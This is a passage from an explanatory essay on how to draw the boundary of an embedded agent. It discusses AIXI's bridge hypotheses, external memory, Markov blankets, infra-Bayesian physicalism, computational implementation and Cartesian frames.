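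Cai also needs a bridge to its own workings, because a single black tile is too simple to do Cai's reasoning. Either the reasoning happens outside the grid, or the world has much more detail than Cai thinks. Bensinger argues that programmers shouldn't fix these bridges permanently, because the programmers aren't certain how an agent's percepts arise from physics, and the agent's hardware may change.

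### Would AIXI find the bridge by itself?

A commenter on Bensinger's post thought that AIXI already does all this. Suppose some program can compute S(t), the state of the universe at time t. Then one of the environments in AIXI's mixture computes S(t) and applies a function f that finds the machine running AIXI and reads its input. This environment predicts the percept f(S(t)). Nobody has to specify f in advance, because the mixture contains every program, and the programs whose bridges predict well will gain weight.

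This seems right as an account of prediction. It resembles the two-part programs in UDASSA, with f playing the role of the claw. The replies concern what AIXI would do with such a bridge.

In one reply, the same commenter pointed out that f might still have a value after the machine stops working. If f means "the electric fields at these points", AIXI would expect to keep receiving percepts even from a smashed machine. Its past data could not correct this expectation, because all of that data came from an intact machine.

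Bensinger replies that AIXI can't have the thought "that machine is me", because it considers only programs that output strings, and no string of percepts means that AIXI has been destroyed. In Wyeth and Hutter's version of the mathematics, though, programs can stop producing output, and the probability not assigned to any next symbol could represent the end of the agent. AIXI would still have to learn which events in the world cause its percepts to stop, and it can't learn this by trying them.

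Another commenter pointed out that f deals only with percepts. When AIXI considers an action, it inserts the action into its model from outside, even though some of the machine's own circuits compute that action. In the model, these circuits use power and give off heat but compute nothing that matters. AIXI might therefore remove its own processor, as an engineer would remove an apparently useless part from a circuit.

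A defender answered that most people know little about their own brains, and many believe in immaterial souls, but they don't drop anvils on their heads. An agent with a good enough model of the world could learn to avoid states in which it stops earning rewards, which would probably protect it from obvious dangers. But the commenter worried about an agent that examines its own circuits closely enough to find parts with no apparent purpose, and a more accurate model of the machine makes it more likely to find them.

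Another proposal does without bridges by giving the agent its own source code. An agent using updateless decision theory would try to prove statements such as "if my program responds to inputs in this way, the world will turn out like that". The agent is then defined as a program text, and it would find itself wherever it could prove that something in the world behaves as that program does. It might find several copies. But its goals have to be about the basic contents of the world. We would have to tell it what a paperclip is in terms of fundamental physics, and we know only what paperclips look like.

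### A notebook inside and outside the boundary

All these models require somebody to decide what belongs to the agent, so we should ask how much that decision matters. Suppose a woman writes in a notebook. If we draw the boundary around her brain, writing is an action and what she sees on the page is a percept. If we draw it around her brain and the notebook together, writing and reading are steps inside the agent, like remembering.

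Moving the boundary doesn't change anything in the world. If we know how her brain works and what is on the page, both descriptions give the same history, including which buttons she presses and when. They can give different answers when we ask what the best possible agent would do, because we then vary everything inside the boundary and keep everything outside it fixed.

Suppose one of eight coloured lamps flashes at random, and a minute later she has to press the button of the same colour. Her brain can hold one bit for that long, so it has two possible states, and the notebook can hold one of four marks.

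With the notebook inside the boundary, the agent has 2 × 4 = 8 states, one for each colour, so the best policy is always right. With the notebook outside, the agent has only two states, but it can make a mark when the lamp flashes and see the mark when it has to press. The two states and four marks still give eight combinations, so the best policy is again always right.

Now suppose the notebook is shut in her bag and she has no time to open it. If we count the notebook as outside the agent, the agent has only two states, so it can press at most two different buttons and be right for at most two of the eight colours. If we count the notebook as part of the agent, the agent still has eight states, and if we let its policy depend on all of them, we will wrongly conclude that she can always be right.

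| Situation | Notebook outside | Notebook inside, any policy allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The page is open when she presses | 100% | 100% |
| The notebook is shut in her bag | 25% | 100% |
| The notebook is shut, but her brain can hold three bits | 100% | 100% |

We can correct the 100 per cent in the middle row by adding a rule that the agent can't use the notebook part of its state while the bag is shut. Both models then give 25 per cent. In general, the choice of boundary affects what the agent can achieve only if we drop some of the physical limits on reading and writing. Theories of ideal agents usually do this by assuming that everything inside the boundary is freely available.

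It also matters whether the agent can read and act in one step. A commenter on the forum post *how to disentangle the past and the future* suggested treating memory as part of the environment and adding reading and writing to the agent's list of actions, but noted that this isn't quite enough, because an agent that reads something and then acts on it has to remember it in between. If our woman has to close the notebook before she can reach the buttons, she is back to two states and 25 per cent. She needs either a bigger memory or a single action such as "read the page and press the button it indicates".

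AIXI's policy can depend on its entire history, including everything it has written. A notebook would give it no new information as long as nobody else wrote in it, so for this purpose AIXI's designers can treat the notebook as part of either the agent or the environment.

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of how agents can manage with less memory. It defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees some other observation came earlier. In the paper's example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. If she later sees a folded corner, she must already have seen that page unfolded, so she doesn't need to remember having seen it. The paper proves that at least one observation can be removed from any history containing an artifact without losing information about what the agent will observe next.

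They also trained simple learning programs to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid. A program with 16 adjustable weights for each action earned more reward when the shortest route was visible on the floor than a program with 64 weights did without the visible route. The route isn't clearly a form of memory, because it would also help someone who had never been there. A trail that the agent leaves as it moves is more like the notebook, and Martin and colleagues report that such trails can also reduce the memory an agent needs.

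Martin and colleagues' definition of external memory depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. An agent has external memory if it would need more internal capacity to do equally well without the artifacts. If we counted the trail as part of the agent, the same program in the same grid would have no external memory. They draw the boundary where a designer would, and even count a robot's camera as part of its environment.

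Their definition of an artifact also requires certainty. If anyone else might have folded the page, the folded corner guarantees nothing about what Alice has seen. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, study agents whose environment can alter their whole memory. Such an agent can sometimes detect a forgery, because its memory may include an action it would never have taken. But an environment can let the agent run for a while, erase its most recent memories, change the last remaining observation, and repeat this forever without the agent being able to detect it.

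Letting the environment change an agent's memory can also change which policy is best. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state. The environment records the agent's action at step 2 and from then on rewards only a different action. With two possible actions, a deterministic agent never earns a reward because it always responds to the same memory with the same action, while an agent that tosses a coin earns one about half the time. If the memory were inside the agent's boundary, where the environment could not change it, a deterministic agent could remember its action at step 2, do the opposite at every later step, and earn a reward each time.

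## Do the physical facts fix where an agent ends?

In the example of the coloured lamps, we had to decide whether the notebook was part of the agent before we could calculate anything. It would be better to start from a description of the world that names no agent and work out where the agents are and where each one ends. Some researchers have looked for an agent's boundary in the statistics of the world, and others in how we summarise the world or in the programs it runs. Others think there is no single boundary.

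### A blanket around the glider

A boundary ought to be something that influences have to pass through. To make this exact, we can represent a world as a network of variables, with an arrow from each variable to every variable that depends on it directly. Choose some of the variables and call them the inside. Their Markov blanket consists of their parents (the variables with arrows leading into the inside), their children (the variables that arrows from the inside lead to), and any other parents of those children. If x is the state of the inside, b the state of the blanket and y the state of everything else, then

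p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) × p(y | b)

So if you know the state of the blanket, finding out about the rest of the world tells you nothing more about the inside.

In the Game of Life, each cell at each step is a variable. Suppose coin tosses set the starting cells, so that we have some probabilities to work with. A cell's parents are the nine cells in the three-by-three block around it one step earlier, and its children are the same nine cells one step later. We can now count the cells in a glider's blanket at a single step:

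| What we count as the glider | Parents | Children | Other parents of the children | Whole blanket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the 5 live cells | 22 | 22 | 41 | 85 |
| the three-by-three box | 25 | 25 | 40 | 90 |
| Beer's 22 cells | 46 | 46 | 56 | 148 |

Each definition of the glider has its own blanket, so we can't use the blanket to choose between definitions. We can't even use it to tell whether there is a glider, because a three-by-three box of dead cells in an empty part of the grid also has a blanket of 90 cells. The arrows come from Conway's rule, which is the same everywhere, so the blanket depends only on the shape we start with and not on which cells are live.

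The blanket is not much like an edge either. More than half of the 85 cells around the five live ones belong to the step before or the step after. Conway's rule is also deterministic, so the 22 parents completely determine the five cells. Someone who knows those 22 can learn nothing more about the five from the rest of the grid, which makes the blanket's other 63 cells unnecessary.

### Is the blanket in the model or in the world?

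The neuroscientist Karl Friston made Markov blankets important in the study of life and mind. According to his free energy principle, living things persist by keeping down their free energy, which is roughly a measure of how unexpected their sensory inputs are. Friston and others have used Markov blankets to say where a living thing ends. They have described the surface of a cell, our sense organs and even a chosen set of nodes on the World Wide Web as Markov blankets.

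Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2020) that this treats two different ideas as one. They call the statistical idea, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a "Pearl blanket". It belongs to a scientist's model and helps to simplify calculations. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings.

One of their main examples is a simulation Friston published in 2013, in which particles drift in a kind of primordial soup and affect one another only at short range. Friston drew a network with an arrow wherever one particle had an electrochemical effect on another. He labelled the eight most densely connected particles as internal, and their parents, children and co-parents in the network as their blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the internal ones, much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

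Bruineberg and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the parents and children of a particle that interacts only at short range will mostly be its neighbours. They also point out that the particles exert ordinary mechanical forces on one another, which Friston left out of the network without explaining why. Including those forces might have changed the blanket. As with the glider, the blanket appeared only after somebody had chosen which particles were internal. They show the same thing with a small made-up network, where moving the label "internal" from one variable to its neighbour changes the blanket.

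Co-parents are also hard to classify. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the world affects the organism, and active states, through which the organism affects the world. A co-parent influences one of the organism's effects without being part of the organism, so it is unclear which group it belongs to. Bruineberg and colleagues found that some papers on the free energy principle put co-parents in one of the two groups and others don't mention them.

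They conclude that people who want to use blankets to settle philosophical questions must either keep to the mathematics, which doesn't establish that the boundary is real, or add assumptions about which networks and variables are the right ones, in which case their answers depend mostly on those assumptions. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about the world from a convenient model. But they think there is a range of intermediate cases between blankets that are merely useful and blankets that are real, which a sharp distinction hides. That may well be true of cells, whose membranes we can find without statistics, but it doesn't help with the glider, which has no membrane.

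### What a laptop shows the rest of the world

Programmers rely on another kind of boundary. Suppose a laptop runs a program that multiplies 12 by 5, adds 3 and prints the answer. The program's text determines that 63 will appear on the screen. It doesn't determine the voltage in any particular transistor, and somebody reading the screen can't work out the voltages, because noise wipes out nearly all that detail before it reaches them. The rest of the world also affects the program through a few facts, such as which keys somebody has pressed. In a model that includes only the facts that pass between them, the program has exact inputs and outputs, even though the laptop has no exact edge.

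Astronomers do much the same with stars. Two distant stars are full of churning plasma, but each affects the other almost entirely through its total mass, momentum and centre position. We can also summarise a glider in empty space by its position and which of the 16 glider patterns it is in, which is enough to predict where it will be at any later step. People who disagree about whether it has five, nine or 22 cells will all write down the same pattern.

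To treat a woman as an agent in this way, we summarise how distant things can affect her and call that her observations. We summarise how she can affect distant things and call that her actions. Her observations hardly change whether we say she begins at the surface of her eye, at the light-sensitive cells or at the optic nerve, because all three carry nearly the same information about things across the room. For her actions, we can count as part of her whatever she assumes she controls when she makes plans, which may include her car while she is driving it.

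This explains how an exact model can describe an agent with a blurred edge. But a summary is only good enough for someone who is far enough away. When a detail that the summary omits has effects outside, programmers say that the abstraction leaks. A summary of Soares's robot could omit its heat until the robot met a box with a thermometer in it. A surgeon who operates on the woman's eye also needs to know more than what she can see across the room. We therefore have to decide whose interactions with the agent the summary must cover, and how sensitive their instruments are. Stars can be summarised too, so we also need some other way to tell which things are agents.

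### The agent as a program

A program's text has no edge in space, so we might avoid the problem by identifying the agent with a program. Updateless decision theory does this because a program's output can affect the world in more than one place. Emmy Model 1 cooperated because she identified herself with the program that both robots were running. The two agents in the symmetrical Life grid also run the same program on the same input, so they can choose an output without knowing which side they are on.

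Kosoy and Appel object in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that this makes the agent responsible for too much. Somebody might run the program with false memories, and an agent that has to allow for those copies can't trust its own memory enough to learn from it. In their theory, an agent's memories count as real only if the world has also run the agent at every earlier stage it remembers. A Boltzmann brain with memories of a life that nobody had lived would fail this test.

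Kosoy wants to remove the boundary between agent and environment because it leads to strange beliefs. Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera. An agent like AIXI describes the world in terms of its own percepts, and "every pixel is black" is a very short description, so the agent can take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black. A physicist would find this theory far more complicated than it needs to be, because they have no reason to give that camera a special place in the laws of nature.

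In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan asks Kosoy how her theory avoids this. Kosoy answers that the agent's hypotheses describe the world from a bird's-eye view. The agent also knows its own source code, and it searches each hypothetical world for places where that code is running. If the code is running somewhere and receiving certain inputs, the agent should expect to see those inputs. The agent can more or less ignore any world where its code isn't running, because it doesn't exist there.

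### Which programs is the world running?

For this search, the agent needs a way to tell whether a world is running a given program. Kosoy and Appel use an operation called the bridge transform. It takes a joint belief about what each program would output and what state the physical world is in, and extends it to cover which programs the world is running.

The idea is that if the world is running a program, a different output would have made a physical difference. To test this, we imagine changing the program's output while leaving the physical state alone. If the result is still consistent with the original belief, then as far as we know the world isn't running the program.

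Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and we don't know which. We believe a certain lamp will be on with probability 0.9 if the output is 0, and with probability 0.2 if it is 1.

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If the output is 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Overlap (the smaller number) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The overlap adds up to 0.3. This part of the lamp's behaviour could be the same whatever the output was, so the probability that the world isn't running the program is at most 0.3. If the lamp were certain to be on for one output and off for the other, the world would definitely be running the program, but if both rows were the same, the lamp would give us no reason to think so.

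The test fails if we assign ordinary probabilities to the output. Suppose we also believed that the output was equally likely to be 0 or 1. Changing every 0 to a 1 would then contradict our belief, because the odds would no longer be even. This would happen even if the lamp had no connection with the program. Kosoy points out that, with ordinary probabilities, the transform would lead us to conclude that nearly every program is always running. We need to be able to leave the output open without giving odds. Infra-Bayesianism allows this by using a set of probability distributions with no weights attached, and judging each act by its lowest expected value under any of them.

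The transform can show that the world is running a program, but never that it isn't, because a closer look might reveal some tiny feature of the world that depends on the program's output. Any acceptable goal has to allow for this, and Kosoy and Appel find that this has odd consequences for a selfish agent. Death must always be the worst outcome, and an extra copy can never make things worse. When there are several copies, only the one that fares best counts. If a glider were about to hit the eastern agent in our grid, a selfish agent of this kind would have no reason to give up anything to stop it as long as the western copy was safe.

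In a later comment on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, its author calls the conflict between this principle and human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing the theory's definitions.

Even without that requirement, the theory doesn't specify where an agent ends. If we applied it to a Life grid, we might learn that the grid was running a certain program on a certain input, but not which cells belonged to the agent. Knowing the program and input may be enough for a decision-maker. Kosoy and Appel also ask whether there is an objective fact about which programs a world is running. If a hypothesis includes some fact about a program's output, the transform always counts that fact as physically manifest, which seems to make the answer depend on what the agent believes. But the agent is part of the world, so once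 it has learned the fact, its memory contains a physical record of it. Kosoy and Appel leave the question open.

### Looking for one machine inside another

A forum proposal treats the same search as a comparison between two programs. It represents both the agent and the world as Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer. A Turing machine has a set of internal states and a tape of symbols. Its current state and the symbol it is reading determine what it writes, which way it moves along the tape and what state it enters next.

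In the simplest version of the proposal, the world contains the agent if we can pair each of the agent's states with one of the world's so that every move the agent would make has a matching move in the world. The matching move must read and write the same symbols, go in the same direction, and lead to the state paired with the agent's next one. A computer could check this quickly. But once the world started running the agent, it could do nothing else until the agent finished, so a falling anvil, for example, could never stop the agent partway.

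A weaker version lets the world do other things between the agent's moves, or stop making those moves and never resume them. This is more like our own situation, but it is very permissive, since the world could rewrite everything on the agent's part of the tape between two moves. Both versions also depend only on the world's list of instructions, not on its history, so a world could contain an agent in this sense without ever running it.

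The result also depends on how somebody happened to write the agent's program. One fix considered in the proposal is to accept any program that computes the same function as the original. But no algorithm can always determine whether two programs compute the same function, so there would be no general way to apply this definition.

### Could a rock run your mind?

A Turing machine comes with a list of states, but a rock doesn't, and somebody has to say which physical conditions of the rock count as which states. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this makes it far too easy to run a program. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, B and A. A glider in empty space never returns to the same position, so we can make a list:

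| Step | Where the glider is | What we call it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at the start | A |
| 1 | one step along its path | B |
| 2 | two steps along | B |
| 3 | three steps along | A |

By this list, the glider has run the program. With a longer list, we could say it had run your mind for an hour. But all the information about your mind would be in the list, just as Cai could explain any colours with a bridge that changed at every step.

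David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a physical system runs a program only if it would also have matched the program in cases that didn't occur. A calculator that shows 5 when we enter 2 + 3 is adding only if it would have shown 7 had we entered 2 + 5. Our list for the glider fails this condition because it covers only the case that occurred. Chalmers found the condition still too weak for programs that take no input, because something as simple as a clock with a dial could meet it. He therefore added a requirement about the parts of a program's state, which usually has many, such as the bits in its memory. Each part must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and these physical parts must affect one another as the program requires.

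The bridge transform excludes the glider for a similar reason. The glider would move the same way whatever your mind did next, so its movement gives us no evidence that the grid is running your mind.

Chalmers's conditions deal with rocks and gliders, but they still allow many objects to count as running the same program. If a laptop meets them, so do the laptop without its lid and the laptop together with the table it stands on. We again have many overlapping candidates for the agent. Someone who identifies the agent with the program can reply that these are several descriptions of one run of the program. But they then need a rule for when two descriptions are of the same run, and we lacked that rule when we tried to count the people on a computer two atoms thick.

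### How close does a copy have to be?

The phrase "the same program" is also imprecise. Suppose an engineer renames a variable in one Emmy's code. The two texts now differ, but the robots will still act alike in every situation. The other robot is still Emmy Model 1 if she is whatever her text computes, but not if she is the text itself. Suppose the engineer next makes the other robot behave differently in a situation that will never arise, then in one that arises once in a million years, and then in one that arises every week. No step in this series is obviously the one at which the agent changes.

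For some decisions she doesn't need to know. Suppose the other robot will do the same as she does with probability m. With the payoffs we used earlier, her expected payoffs are

cooperate: 3 × m + 0 × (1 − m) = 3m
defect: 1 × m + 5 × (1 − m) = 5 − 4m

Cooperating is better whenever m is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The other robot therefore only needs to be a close enough copy, whether or not we call it the same agent. This assumes, as before, that she may treat her own choice as evidence about the other robot's.

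The question is harder for people, because nobody wrote our source code. We could describe a brain with a program that tracks each neuron or with one that tracks each molecule. These are different programs, and a simulation that ran one might not run the other. An agent in Kosoy and Appel's theory starts with its own source code, so before applying the theory to a person, we would have to choose a program for her. There are many candidates, just as there are for her body.

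### Choosing the rows and columns

We could instead accept that there are many ways to divide a world into an agent and an environment, and study them all together. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, gives a simple way to write each of them down. A frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a rule that says which world results from each combination. In his example, someone either carries an umbrella or doesn't, and it either rains or stays sunny. There are four possible worlds, such as *ur*, in which she has an umbrella and it rains:

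```
                 rain   sun
umbrella          ur     us
no umbrella       nr     ns
```

The rows belong to the agent and the columns to the environment. If we swap the rows and columns, the weather becomes the agent and the person with the umbrella becomes its environment, but the four worlds stay the same.

We can also read off what the agent is able to observe. Garrabrant says that she can observe whether it is raining if, for any two of her options, she has an option that amounts to taking the first if it rains and the second if it doesn't. The table above has no row for "carry the umbrella only if it rains", so she can't. If she looks out of the window before she leaves, she has two more rows:

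```
                        rain   sun
always carry it          ur     us
never carry it           nr     ns
carry it only in rain    ur     ns
carry it only in sun     nr     us
```

This is why *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes the rows as ways the agent can choose to be, rather than as actions. By its definition, which doesn't mention eyes or cameras, seeing the rain just means being able to act differently because of it.

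*Cartesian Frames Definitions* includes two extreme frames. In one, the agent has a single option and the environment determines everything. In the other, there is a single environment and the agent can pick any world. More useful frames lie between these. In a football match, we might treat a whole team as the agent, with the pitch and the other team as its environment, or treat one player as the agent and include her teammates in the environment.

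The two Emmys show how much can depend on the choice. Write CD for the world in which Emmy Model 1 cooperates and the other robot defects, and so on. Here is a frame in which the agent is one robot, beside one in which the agent is the program that both are running:

```
one robot                              the program

             other C   other D
cooperate      CC        CD            cooperate   CC
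defect         DC        DD            defect      DD
```

Defecting gives the better outcome in each column of the left table, while cooperating gives the better outcome in the right table. The disagreement about what Emmy should do is now about which table describes her situation.

A complete description of the world includes only one entry from each table, the one for what both robots in fact do. It leaves out the worlds that don't happen. In a Life grid, we can work out some of those worlds by changing a few cells and running Conway's rule again. But we have to choose which cells to change, which is the same as choosing which part of the grid to treat as the agent.

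### Four conditions for being an agent

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can't say whether something is an agent until we have made choices of this kind. They start from a standard definition, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a thing meets each of these four conditions depends on a choice we have to make.

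Their argument about boundaries uses an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. When someone holds a stick, we may count it as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. The boundary of a learning program is no clearer, since we could draw it around the program's whole neural network and its random number generator, or around only the last few layers. The choice can change which policy is best, as it did with the notebook shut in the woman's bag.

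A bird that flaps its wings seems to be the source of its own movement, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't. Researchers have tried to define this difference precisely with models of cause and effect. Abel and colleagues point out that whether such a model contains an agent depends on which variables its builder chose to include.

We can attribute goals to almost anything. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. Observing behaviour isn't enough to show whether a goal is real, because any behaviour is optimal for an agent that is indifferent to every outcome. We therefore need an extra principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to tell real goals from trivial ones.

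Whether a thing adjusts its behaviour depends on what we count as a change. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, so its output changes. But it follows the same rule the whole time, so we could equally say that its behaviour hasn't changed.

Abel and colleagues call their argument philosophical and don't offer a formal proof. Their examples show that we need to make these choices, but Abel and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the choices are arbitrary. We can't say whether a man is tall without deciding whom to compare him with, but some comparisons are more sensible than others. The analogy with reference frames in physics is also incomplete. A passenger on a train and someone on the platform measure different speeds for the same ball, but each can calculate the other's result exactly. Nobody has given a general rule for converting a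 verdict about agency from one frame to another. The argument about adjustment may show only that we use the word "change" in two ways.

### What makes one frame better than another?

Abel and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose a frame, but they suggest starting with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat something as an agent when this helps us explain and predict what it does. Suppose we record every minute for a day whether a heater is on, which takes 1,440 bits. If we know the temperature of the room, the sentence "it tries to keep the room at 20 degrees" replaces nearly all of those bits. Saying that a rock wants to reach the bottom of the hill saves nothing, because we can already use gravity to predict where it will go.

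The same standard excludes many boundaries. If we drew a line around half the thermostat and half a teapot, we would need a much longer description of how the resulting object behaved. But the standard still leaves more than one boundary, because the thermostat is equally easy to predict with or without its plastic cover.

A good frame should also give the agent only options that it really has. We broke this rule when we let the woman's policy depend on a notebook she couldn't open. The frame with one Emmy as the agent may have the same fault. If both robots run the same code on the same input, no output of that code will lead to CD or DC, so a table of what the program can bring about shouldn't include them. But an engineer considering rewiring just one robot needs both entries, because a change to one body could produce either world. The physical facts settle which worlds would follow from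 a given change, but not which change we are asking about.

So a theorem proved within a frame still holds for anything that fits the frame. Defecting is better for any agent whose situation is the table on the left, and cooperating is better for any agent whose situation is the table on the right. But we can't determine from the proofs which table describes Emmy's situation. To apply either result to a real machine, we have to check separately that the machine has the options in the rows and that its choice among them doesn't change the columns.

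If several frames fit equally well, we can treat them like precisifications and check whether a result is true in all of them. For example, the woman whose notebook lay open could always press the right button, whether or not we counted the notebook as part of her. If a result differs between frames, we have to say which frame we mean.

### From boundaries to personal identity

*Footnote on Agent-boundaries vs Personal-Identity* treats the question of where an agent ends as different from the question of what makes a future person you. It suggests that progress on the first will help with the second more than the other way round, because we can study agents by looking at the world, whereas the study of personal identity also has to deal with subjective experience, and it is unclear how science can do that. The essay presents this as more a hope than an argument.

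One result does seem to carry over. If you are a program, an exact copy of you is the same agent as long as you both receive the same inputs, so you don't need to ask which is the original. This would help someone who has to choose a policy for both copies, but it would be less helpful to the patient who asked his doctor whether he would wake up in the simulation, because he already knew that the computer would run his program.

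Philosophers have also helped the study of artificial agents. They developed supervaluation and the other treatments of borderline cases for clouds, cats and people long before anyone applied them to such agents. We have just used one of these treatments to decide when a theorem can still hold after a change of frame.
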